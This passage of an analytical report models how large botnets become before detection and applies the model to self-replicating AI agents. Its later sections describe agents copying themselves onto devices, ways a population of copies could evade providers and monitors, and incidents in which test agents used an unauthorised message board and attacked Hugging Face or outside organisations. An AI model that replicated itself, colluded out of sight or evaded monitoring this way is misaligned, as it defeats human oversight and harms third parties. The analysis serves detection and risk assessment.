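| Mirai | 30 days | no count, probably 65,000 to 200,000 | no single disruption | | analysis of the malicious software |
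| 911 S5 | 8 years | nearly 200,000 | about 140,000 | addresses for rent, three months earlier | researchers traced rented addresses |
| VPNFilter | about 2 years | at least 500,000 | no separate figure | | not stated |
| XCPE | about 2 years or more | over 1.3 million | over 1.3 million | devices with the built-in software | a joint investigation of television boxes |
| NetNut | up to 9 years | at least 2 million | at least 2 million | Google's estimate of devices | security firms linked it to the Popa botnet |
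| Kimwolf | about 4 months or less | over 2 million | over 3 million, with three other botnets | devices infected by March 2026 | attacks |
| Carna | about a year | few (357,000 while running) | shut itself down | | its operator's announcement |
| Emotet | not known | not known | about 1.6 million | computers infected over nine months | not known |
| Qakbot | not known | not known | over 700,000 | infections over four years | not known |
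| Sality | not known | not known | over 15,000 | machines the operator could reach | not known |

Nine of the 14 networks have a usable count from around the time they were exposed. The counts range from about 900 to over two million, or from about 100 if only the devices in the KV botnet's main cluster are counted. The delays vary about as widely, from one day to about nine years, and don't consistently rise or fall with size.

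No single size threshold for detection fits both the KV botnet, which researchers recognised when it had about 900 devices, and Carna, which ran on hundreds of thousands of devices for most of a year without anyone exposing it.

The disruption figures are even less useful, because most of them count something other than the live population. The headline figure for Qakbot was 700,000, but the operation removed the malware from only "tens of thousands" of computers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Some infected computers were probably switched off that day, but the live population still seems to have been a tenth of the headline figure or less.

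### A model based on device-hours

Differences in growth rate could explain part of this spread. A fast-growing botnet gets large before anyone has had much time to notice it, while a slow-growing one has to stay hidden for months to reach a modest size. The following model illustrates the effect with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a network starts with one bot and grows exponentially at rate g per hour, so that after t hours it has n = e^(gt) bots. Every bot has the same detection rate per device-hour, c. By the time the network reaches n bots, it has used (n − 1)/g device-hours, or about n/g if n is large. The chance that nobody has noticed it by then is about

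exp(−c n / g)

and the mean size at discovery is about g/c.

The total of n/g device-hours is what the network would accumulate by running at its present size for 1.44 doubling times. That is 1.8 hours for a network that doubles every 75 minutes and 43 days for one that doubles every 30 days. The slower network has therefore faced a much greater risk of detection by the time it reaches a given size.

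With c = 0.00001 per hour, the model gives these results:

| Doubling time | Mean size at discovery | Time needed to reach that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 minutes | about 55,000 | 20 hours |
| 1 day | about 2,900 | 11 or 12 days |
| 30 days | about 96 | 198 days |

Each of the three networks has used about 100,000 device-hours (1/c) when it reaches its mean size at discovery. If the model is right, any detection threshold depends on the number of device-hours, not the number of devices.

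Detection becomes likely over a wide range of sizes rather than at a sharp threshold. About 5% of botnets that double every 75 minutes would be detected before reaching 2,800 bots, and another 5% would pass 166,000 undetected. Chance alone can therefore produce a 58-fold difference in size at detection between two botnets that behave identically and face the same observers.

Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, proved the exact version of this result for infectious diseases, with outbreaks in mind such as swine fever on a farm, where the whole herd is culled after a farmer notices one sick animal. If each infected animal has a constant chance per hour of revealing the outbreak, the number infected at first detection follows a geometric distribution. The chance of finding exactly k infected is p(1 − p)^(k−1), so small outbreaks are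 always more likely than large ones, but the distribution has a long tail. When no infection ever ends, p = c/(c + g), and the mean is 1 + g/c.

Their proof also covers infections that end, however their durations are distributed. For small c, the mean live population at detection is still close to g/c, where g is the net growth rate, but the cumulative footprint is larger. Raptor Train's bots lasted 17.44 days on average. If a network with that turnover doubled every 30 days, its footprint at discovery would be about 3.5 times its live population.

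Investigators can estimate only the ratio g/c from sizes at discovery. A botnet found at 50,000 devices may have grown fast and been conspicuous, or grown slowly and been well hidden. *Probabilistic Models for the (sub)Tree(s) of Life* (2016) describes extra information that can help. If a hospital screens all its patients as soon as it finds one case, it also learns how long each infected patient has been there, which gives some information about how the infection spread. Similarly, investigators could use an operator's database with the date of each infection to reconstruct a botnet's growth rate and then estimate c. Qakbot's database can't be used this way for the botnet's discovery because it starts at least a decade too late.

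### Running the model in reverse

A network that doubles every 30 days has a growth rate g of about 0.001 per hour, so g/c is a million devices when the detection rate c is about one in a billion per device per hour. At that rate, the network has roughly a one in three chance of reaching a million devices unnoticed. The chance falls to about 4% if c is three in a billion, and to about 1 in 30,000 if c is one in a hundred million.

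This is good evidence of a low detection rate only if the network was chosen for some reason other than its survival. If 30,000 similar networks had started and only the luckiest became famous, a rate of one in a hundred million would be possible.

The real cases allow a similar but rougher calculation. Multiplying a network's typical number of live devices by how long it ran before somebody recognised it gives the device-hours it used in that time. Several of these entries assume a constant size, which is certainly wrong for the early months.

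| Network | Basis | Device-hours before discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Witty worm | up to 12,000 machines for a few hours | tens of thousands at most |
| KV botnet, main cluster | under 100 devices for up to 22 months | up to 1.6 million |
| Conficker | about 100,000 addresses for about a day | 1 to 4 million |
| Mirai | 65,000 to 200,000 devices for 30 days | 50 to 140 million |
| Raptor Train | about 14,000 devices for about 3 years | about 400 million |
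| Kimwolf | growth to 2 million devices in about 4 months | 0.4 to 3 billion |
| Carna | about 357,000 devices for about 9 months | over 2 billion, without outside discovery |
| 911 S5 | up to 200,000 proxies for 8 years | up to 14 billion |

The KV cluster and Conficker fit the model surprisingly well. Conficker was about a thousand times larger, but the KV cluster ran several hundred times longer, so their total device-hours were similar. The other networks don't fit a single detection rate, because the device-hour totals span more than five orders of magnitude, a wider range than the sizes the model was supposed to explain.

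A single discovery is poor evidence of a network's detection rate, which could easily be four times higher than the table implies or forty times lower. But that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between Witty, which ruined its victims' disks, and 911 S5, which let people keep using a working VPN, so their detection rates must have been very different.

Kimwolf doesn't fit well with the idea that attacks quickly expose a botnet, because it used more device-hours than Mirai. But two million devices add up to 48 million device-hours in a single day, and the January date is only the latest possible date for the first report.

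### When speed doesn't matter

The model assumes that bots risk exposure for as long as they are active. For some botnets, though, most of the risk comes at the moment of infection, when a user might report a suspicious email or an antivirus program might examine the new file.

*The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* contains a model of this kind for the Alpha variant of the coronavirus. Each infected person has a fixed chance, p, of having their virus sampled and sequenced, so the number of infections up to the first sequenced case is again geometric. Its mean is 1/p, regardless of the growth rate. If each installation of a bot had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the network, discovery would come after 100,000 installations on average, whether they took a week or ten years. That would be a rough size threshold for the cumulative footprint.

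Scanning speed also doesn't affect how large a worm is, on average, when it leaves its first trace. A worm that scans twice as fast grows twice as fast, but it also hits a telescope twice as often. The ratio g/c is therefore the number of vulnerable devices divided by the number of monitored addresses. For Code Red's 360,000 vulnerable machines and a block of 256 unused addresses, it is about 1,400. A small company with such a block would on average have received its first packet when the worm had infected about 1,400 machines. For the largest telescopes the ratio is far below one, so they would usually record the first infected machine.

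Speed matters again as soon as somebody has to interpret the packet. The pandemic study *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* gives a formula for the average number of cases before detection:

cases ≈ d × R^k / p

If each case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the detection system (p = 1/1,000), one such case is enough to raise the alarm (d = 1), and there is no delay (k = 0), an outbreak reaches 1,000 cases on average before it is detected. If each case infects two people (R = 2), a delay of five generations of infection (k = 5) raises that average to 32,000.

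Requiring more signs also makes the size at discovery more predictable. In the device-hour model, if an analyst needs ten independent signs rather than one, the average size at discovery is ten times larger, but the 95th percentile falls from 58 times the 5th percentile to about three times. There could therefore be a fairly sharp threshold for botnets with the same behaviour, growth rate and observers. The famous cases differ in all of these, so they can't show whether such a threshold exists.

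### What breaks the model

The risk that a real bot will be detected varies over time. In its last eight years, Sality mainly installed a program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the victim's clipboard, so that payments went to the operator. CrowdStrike also describes three notable flooding attacks by the botnet, against an Arabic financial forum in 2016, a Ukrainian forum the day after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and a Russian cryptocurrency exchange in 2023. The hours around such attacks probably carried more risk than months of swapping addresses. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular week.

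Bots aren't discovered independently of one another either. On 21 September 2016, ten providers' networks held 44.3% of Mirai's bots, and a hundred networks held 78.6%, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. A provider that checks its customers' traffic may find thousands of bots in one afternoon, but if it never checks, another thousand bots on its network add almost nothing to the chance of discovery. An analyst who finds a command server can also find many of the bots that use it, as happened with the KV botnet.

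Observers learn, so the detection rate changes over time. Trapman and Bootsma expected doctors to find cases faster after the first detection of a disease, because they would be looking for its symptoms. Prior knowledge affects botnet detection in the same way. Falliere found Sality's version 4 early because he was studying its predecessor, and Kimwolf was related to a botnet that security companies were already watching. The sizes at which people noticed these two botnets are therefore poor guides to how large an unfamiliar one could grow unnoticed.

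Operators can also lower the rate. Mirai's scanner skipped a fixed list of 340.2 million addresses, about 8% of the IPv4 address space, and its developers could have added known telescopes to that list. After Microsoft's emergency patch in October 2008, CAIDA's telescope showed no sign of an outbreak. CAIDA considered that attackers might be avoiding the telescope's addresses, or that defenders might have responded in time. Neither explanation was needed after Conficker appeared in the telescope's data four weeks later.

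The biggest problem with identifying a threshold may be the long delay between recording a botnet's traces and recognizing them. Cloudflare reports that by Mirai's second day, it produced half of all Telnet scans reaching one set of honeypots, but nobody published a description of it for another four weeks. Infected devices kept adding evidence to records that already held plenty. During that month, the chance of discovery depended mainly on when somebody would examine the evidence and understand it, and a few thousand more or fewer bots would hardly have changed that chance.

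A botnet's growth also slows or stops. Once its size has levelled off, it will be about that size whenever it is discovered. 911 S5 had nearly 200,000 proxies for sale in mid-2022, but it may have had about as many for years, so that number doesn't show how large the network was when it first became detectable.

### The networks missing from the table

The table contains no network that went completely undiscovered, so it underrepresents quiet botnets as well as undercounting the total. People find conspicuous botnets quickly but miss quiet ones for years, so the networks still hidden at any moment are quieter on average than those already found. The closest example of an undiscovered network is Carna, which is known only because its operator wanted credit for the census.

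Small discoveries are also missing from the published cases, since few people write about a botnet with 40 bots. Suppose defenders find 1,000 botnets in a year, 990 of them with fewer than 1,000 devices and ten with more than 100,000. If only the ten make the news, botnets will appear to become detectable at around 100,000 devices, although 99% of those found had fewer than 1,000. Real reporting isn't that selective, but the thousands of small command servers that Shadowserver was tracking in 2010 suggest that it heavily favors large botnets.

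Takedowns also filter the sample, because police and companies have limited time and presumably prefer cases with many victims or large losses. Their announcements tend to lead with the largest number they can defend. Sality's peak of one million was 67 times the number of machines its operator could still reach, and 911 S5's 19 million addresses were 95 times the number it usually had for sale. Neither headline figure measures the live population, so neither shows that operators can build enormous networks before anyone acts, though that might be true.

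The start dates are uncertain in a different way. Mirai's is known to the minute because a network telescope happened to retain the data, while the start date for 911 S5 is when its operator registered a domain. U.S. officials date Qakbot's creation to 2008, according to Silicon Republic's *International team takes down major Qakbot malware system* (2023), but the year alone doesn't show how many months passed before the first report.

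*Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* estimates when an outbreak began from the dates of the first observed cases and a model of how the disease spreads from one person. The method assumes that the way the disease spreads and the chance of detection stay constant during those early weeks. A botnet's start date could be estimated in the same way, but using the result as evidence for the device-hour model would be circular, because that model makes the same assumptions.

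### Could overlapping discoveries show how many were missed?

The two-list calculation used to estimate Conficker's unseen addresses could, in principle, also estimate how many botnets go undetected. Suppose one team finds 40 botnets in a year and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the teams found 58 different botnets, so they would have missed about 42.

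A related method needs only the number of times each case turned up. *Novel Use of Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Completeness of Contact Tracing* applied it to records from an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which listed 792 patients with at least one known contact. From the distribution of contacts per patient, the study estimated that the list was missing eight patients with contacts, making it about 99% complete.

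For botnets, the equivalent would be the number of teams that independently found each one. Suppose 100 botnets are known and the number of finders follows the same geometric pattern. If each known botnet had ten finders on average, only about 11 botnets would be undiscovered. If the average were 1.25, about 400 would be undiscovered.

Nobody seems to have published the list of independent discoveries that this would need, and it would be hard to make because security companies exchange files and data and often publish together. Three firms revealed the link between NetNut and Popa on the same day, which can hardly count as three independent discoveries. Such sharing makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed botnets too low. Inconsistent names have the opposite effect. Treating Eleven11bot and RapperBot as separate botnets, for example, would lose a match and make the estimate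 too high.

Even a perfect list would cover only the networks that at least one team could have found. If every team relied on network telescopes, their results could agree almost completely and still miss the software built into television boxes. A useful comparison would need teams with different methods, such as one that studies scanning and another that buys devices and takes them apart.

### Did detection improve between 2008 and 2026?

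More organisations now seem able to see parts of a botnet. In *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice thanked 20 companies and non-profits for their help against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. They included cloud companies, PayPal and the PlayStation maker Sony Interactive Entertainment, all of which see traffic that no telescope receives. But a long list of partners isn't new, since the response to Conficker also involved a few dozen organisations.

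Botnets have changed how they spread. Conficker and Mirai scanned random addresses, while Kimwolf spread through proxy networks and XCPE came preinstalled. More monitoring should raise the detection rate and lower the size at discovery if botnets keep behaving the same way, but better monitoring of one kind of behaviour could push operators towards another. The typical size at discovery could then stay the same or even increase.

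The instruments have changed too. Geoff Huston, of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, and his co-authors compared unwanted internet traffic with the findings of a 2004 study. They reported that in the six years since, the types of malicious activity and the quantity and quality of unused address space had changed greatly. Telescope counts from 2008 and 2026 therefore wouldn't be directly comparable, even for identical worms.

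Detection can also get faster without this showing in publication dates. IT-Online reports that the security company TrendAI identified 41,651 XCPE devices in South African homes between June and October 2026, before Google and its partners announced the disruption in November. At least one partner was therefore counting infected devices for months before the public heard about the network. If companies now keep more discoveries private until a takedown, the time to first public report could grow even if they detect botnets sooner.

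Detection delays will also look shorter for recent botnets than for older ones, even if detection hasn't improved, because the recent botnets that take longest to find haven't been found yet. A botnet that started in 2024 can appear in the table only if somebody found it within about two years, whereas one that started in 2014 could have gone undetected for up to twelve.

A fairer comparison would use only botnets that became public within about two years of starting, and the table has size estimates for five of these. Conficker had over 100,000 machines in 2008, Mirai probably 65,000 to 200,000 in 2016, VPNFilter at least 500,000 in 2018, the KV botnet about 900 in 2023 and Kimwolf over two million by January 2026. These sizes show no downward trend. But with only five botnets that behaved so differently, even a large improvement in monitoring might not be visible in their sizes.

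## How far does the evidence apply to self-copying AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, visit websites and send messages over many steps. Some researchers worry about agents that start copies of themselves without authorisation. The copies could run on rented, stolen or borrowed computers, or they could be small programs that send every request to a model on a commercial provider's computers.

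Nobody seems to have documented a population of self-copying AI agents outside a test. An estimate of how large one could get before people noticed therefore has to combine the botnet cases with laboratory results and a few incidents that are similar in some respects.

### Can current models copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself with a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining computing power and money, copying a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), starting a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. In one round, AISI tested seven models, and the best scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines.

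AISI's latest RepliBench results seem to be from the third quarter of 2025. Several of the skills were improving, but only in simplified environments that the testers controlled.

Models have improved a lot since then. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into vulnerable test servers and installed working copies of themselves, which repeated the process on new targets. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents after a single instruction.

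Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic with cheap devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, completed the whole cycle, as did stronger models. But the devices in that test were imitations that let anyone in without a password, according to the Czech news report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (Centrum.cz, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

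*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. That rating rests on two studies from 2025, one of them AISI's, and doesn't reflect newer experiments. But the review's main criticism still applies to them: no study has shown agents copying themselves for long without human help while also having to find resources and avoid detection. Some models can now copy themselves between machines under easy conditions, but surviving for months while real owners, hosting companies and police try to remove them is much harder.

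### What each copy needs

A bot costs its operator very little because the device's owner pays for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. Malicious software can also be tiny. The Slammer worm fit into one small packet, whereas a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte.

A model also needs a lot of memory. Anthropic's researchers had to spread one with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes because each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes, Centrum.cz reports. Anthropic estimates that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which had about two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, so it would contain far fewer agents than bots. Together, the devices would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in data centres.

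| | Botnet | Agents that carry their own model | Agents that call a provider's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What each copy needs | one infected device | a powerful server or several cheap devices | a small server and access to an account |
| Who pays | the device's owner | the owner, or whoever rents the server | whoever pays for the account |
| Network traffic | short commands, plus any scans, spam or attacks | gigabytes to move the model, then possibly little | a request to the provider at every step |
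| Who could notice | telescopes, antivirus companies, internet providers, victims | hosting companies, device owners, victims | the model provider, hosting companies, victims |
| How alike the copies are | nearly identical software | the same model, but it can act differently on each device | the same model and at first the same instructions |

### What changes the detection rate

Agents should be easier to notice than bots because running a model costs money. A company gets a bill when somebody else uses its account, whereas a household rarely sees any cost from a bot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an attack agent that criminals designed to run on other people's models without paying. Symantec found it with a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests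 from tens of thousands of addresses, and in the summer of 2026 it captured the agent's full instructions. The agent was a criminal tool, not a self-copying population, but a population that relied on other people's models would also have to search for them and could connect to the same honeypots.

Agents may also have to deal with more people than most bots do. A proxy bot only passes traffic along, but an agent that has to pay for its own computing needs to open accounts and earn or steal money. Any customer, victim or hosting company it deals with might complain. It could also attract attention by mistake. A half-finished installation might crash a television box, and a model running constantly could slow the box down enough for the owner to notice, just as people noticed the Morris Worm when it slowed down their computers.

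Other differences make agents harder to notice. Agents on rented servers don't need to scan the internet, so a network telescope might never record them. Agents may also lack a common fingerprint like Mirai's, because a model can work out a different approach for each device.

Many people also run agents legitimately. A hosting company may be able to see that an agent has rented a server and is running day and night, but not whether anyone authorised it. Observers had the same difficulty with 911 S5's proxies.

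The agents in Anthropic's experiments were slow. According to Centrum.cz, the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours just to get running on a new device, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a population to double over days, not minutes or hours. Slow growth helps defenders in the device-hour model, but it helps much less if most of the risk of detection comes from what the agents do, since slow agents also do less in an hour.

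Suppose a population of agents doubles every four days. If each copy were as conspicuous as a bot in the KV botnet's main cluster, people would notice the population at around 12,000 copies on average. If each were as inconspicuous as one of 911 S5's proxies, the average would be around 100 million, and the agents would probably run out of suitable machines before anyone noticed them. Both figures are very rough because each comes from a single discovery, but they are so far apart that the growth rate alone is little help in predicting how large the population would be when people noticed it.

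### Agents that copy only their instructions

An AI agent can copy itself without copying the model it runs on. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a commercial model into an agent that can keep working on its own. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, hold everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The program itself is free to download, and the model stays on the provider's servers. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files.

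In online discussions that spring, people called agents that could spread this way "personality self-replicators". The argument is that current models can easily copy a few text files to a server and install a free program there. Paying for the server and the model is harder, but some hosting is free and agents may be able to earn money. Such agents could therefore appear before any that can steal or run a model themselves. The agents can also edit their own files, so copies would start to differ, and the versions that spread best would become more common.

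Self-copying agents' dependence on a model provider gives defenders an advantage they rarely have with botnets. Each time a copy acts, it must send its instructions and recent history to the provider. Only a few companies sell models good enough to run these agents, so one company might receive messages from every copy. Defenders usually get such a complete view of a botnet only when they seize the operator's records. A provider that identified one copy could search for others with similar instructions or the same payment details and cut them all off.

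Critics of this idea reply that finding the first copy could be very hard. Providers together process tens of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and nobody knows in advance which instructions to search for. Copies could also reword their instructions or move to another provider. Ordinary businesses also run automated services that open accounts and rent servers, so this activity doesn't prove that an agent is copying itself.

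Others doubt that the agents would spread far enough for detection to matter. The best models are expensive to run, often stop to ask for permission, and usually refuse to do anything clearly harmful. Websites also have checks meant to stop automated programs from opening accounts. On this view, many clumsy attempts would fail before one succeeded, and defenders could learn from the failures.

This advantage disappears if the agents switch to a model they can run themselves. In the spring, one participant expected freely available models to become good enough in six to nine months. The results with GLM-5.2 make that look reasonable, although Anthropic's tests were simplified.

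### The Hugging Face attack

The nearest real case is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing. They were not a self-spreading population, because OpenAI had started them on its own systems.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

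OpenAI's technical report and the company's summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | an agent left the first note for other agents | nobody, as far as is known |
| Late May | agents were exchanging messages | a team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool raised an alert | OpenAI's staff on call, who let the test continue |
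| 5 July | a second alert followed an outage | OpenAI's responders, but their leaders didn't know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | a new alert started an investigation | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | OpenAI, with information from Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | the public |

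Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly and, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credited its own monitoring, which used a language model to pick out suspicious events. The company recognised that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack but didn't know which model the agents used. Its log of more than 17,000 events recorded the attackers' actions but not the number of agents.

If all 1,200 agents on the message board had run from the evening of 8 July until the end of 13 July, they would have used about 150,000 agent-hours. Many stopped earlier, so the real total must be lower, and even 150,000 is far less than Conficker's total before it was first reported. But the number of agents probably had little to do with their discovery. They broke into a company that monitors its own systems, and a much smaller group doing the same might have been noticed just as fast.

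OpenAI's slower response shows the risk of relying on the provider. The company ran the agents and had extensive records of their activity, yet it took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting of the messages to understand what had happened. As with Mirai, the evidence was on record well before anyone understood it. The people who received the early alerts didn't realise what they meant.

A provider may still be able to detect more among its customers than this case suggests, because the tests ran without some of the monitoring that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the agents' actions. This is some evidence that OpenAI would have noticed sooner with its usual monitoring, although such actions are easier to find when you already know that something went wrong.

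### Ten test runs and eight dental-clinic computers

AISI had a much smaller incident in the same month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The incident involved only ten runs, but they took place on the computers of an organisation that expects agents to misbehave and has a security team to watch for it, whereas a household with a television box has nothing comparable.

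Criminals have also started using AI to run ordinary botnets. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a man who used Gemini CLI, Google's AI assistant for programmers, to control eight computers in a dental clinic. He typed instructions in Russian, and the assistant wrote the software, managed the command server and checked which bots were online.

Trend Micro learned how the botnet's operator worked from more than 200 session logs covering 19 March to 21 April 2026, but doesn't say how it got them. Security software had already begun to block connections to his old command server, although that doesn't mean anyone had recognised the botnet.

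This botnet was tiny, and it was discovered through the operator's own records. It also didn't copy itself. When the operator asked for a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, the assistant refused. Every instruction he typed went to Google's model, so Google could have noticed him, but Trend Micro doesn't mention any alert from Google.

### Would people notice while the population was small?

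Anthropic's experiments came a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could use a botnet to take over the whole internet within a year. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) collected reactions to the experiments. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but warned against treating it as a prediction. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain.

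In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. If he is right, the botnet cases should be a fairly good guide to AI agents that spread through hacked devices. They are a worse guide to agents that rent servers and call a provider's model, because those agents don't need to infect devices.

These commentators mostly discussed how likely or dangerous such a population is, not how large it would be when noticed. There are good reasons to expect early detection. The first agents to spread would probably be unreliable and leave failed attempts behind. Each copy would need far more computing power than a bot, and somebody would have to pay for it. If the agents attacked companies, as OpenAI's did, the companies might notice within days.

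But the incidents so far are a biased sample. OpenAI's and AISI's agents ran inside organisations that logged the agents' actions and had staff assigned to respond to alerts. Agents that avoided well-monitored companies and stayed on neglected devices would have far fewer people watching them. They would also be missing from any list of known cases, as the quietest botnets are.

The case for late detection is strongest for agents that carry their own model, because no model provider would see their requests and many of the cheap devices they could use belong to people who never check them. Zhou and Freeman argue that these agents would be hard to shut down because there is no central point to switch off, but that doesn't make them hard to notice. Defenders found Sality years before they could disrupt it.

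If each copy of an agent needed 15 devices, XCPE's 1.3 million devices would be enough for nearly 90,000 copies. But the agents would have a harder time than XCPE's preinstalled software did, because they would have to break into each device and keep a model running on it without the owner noticing.
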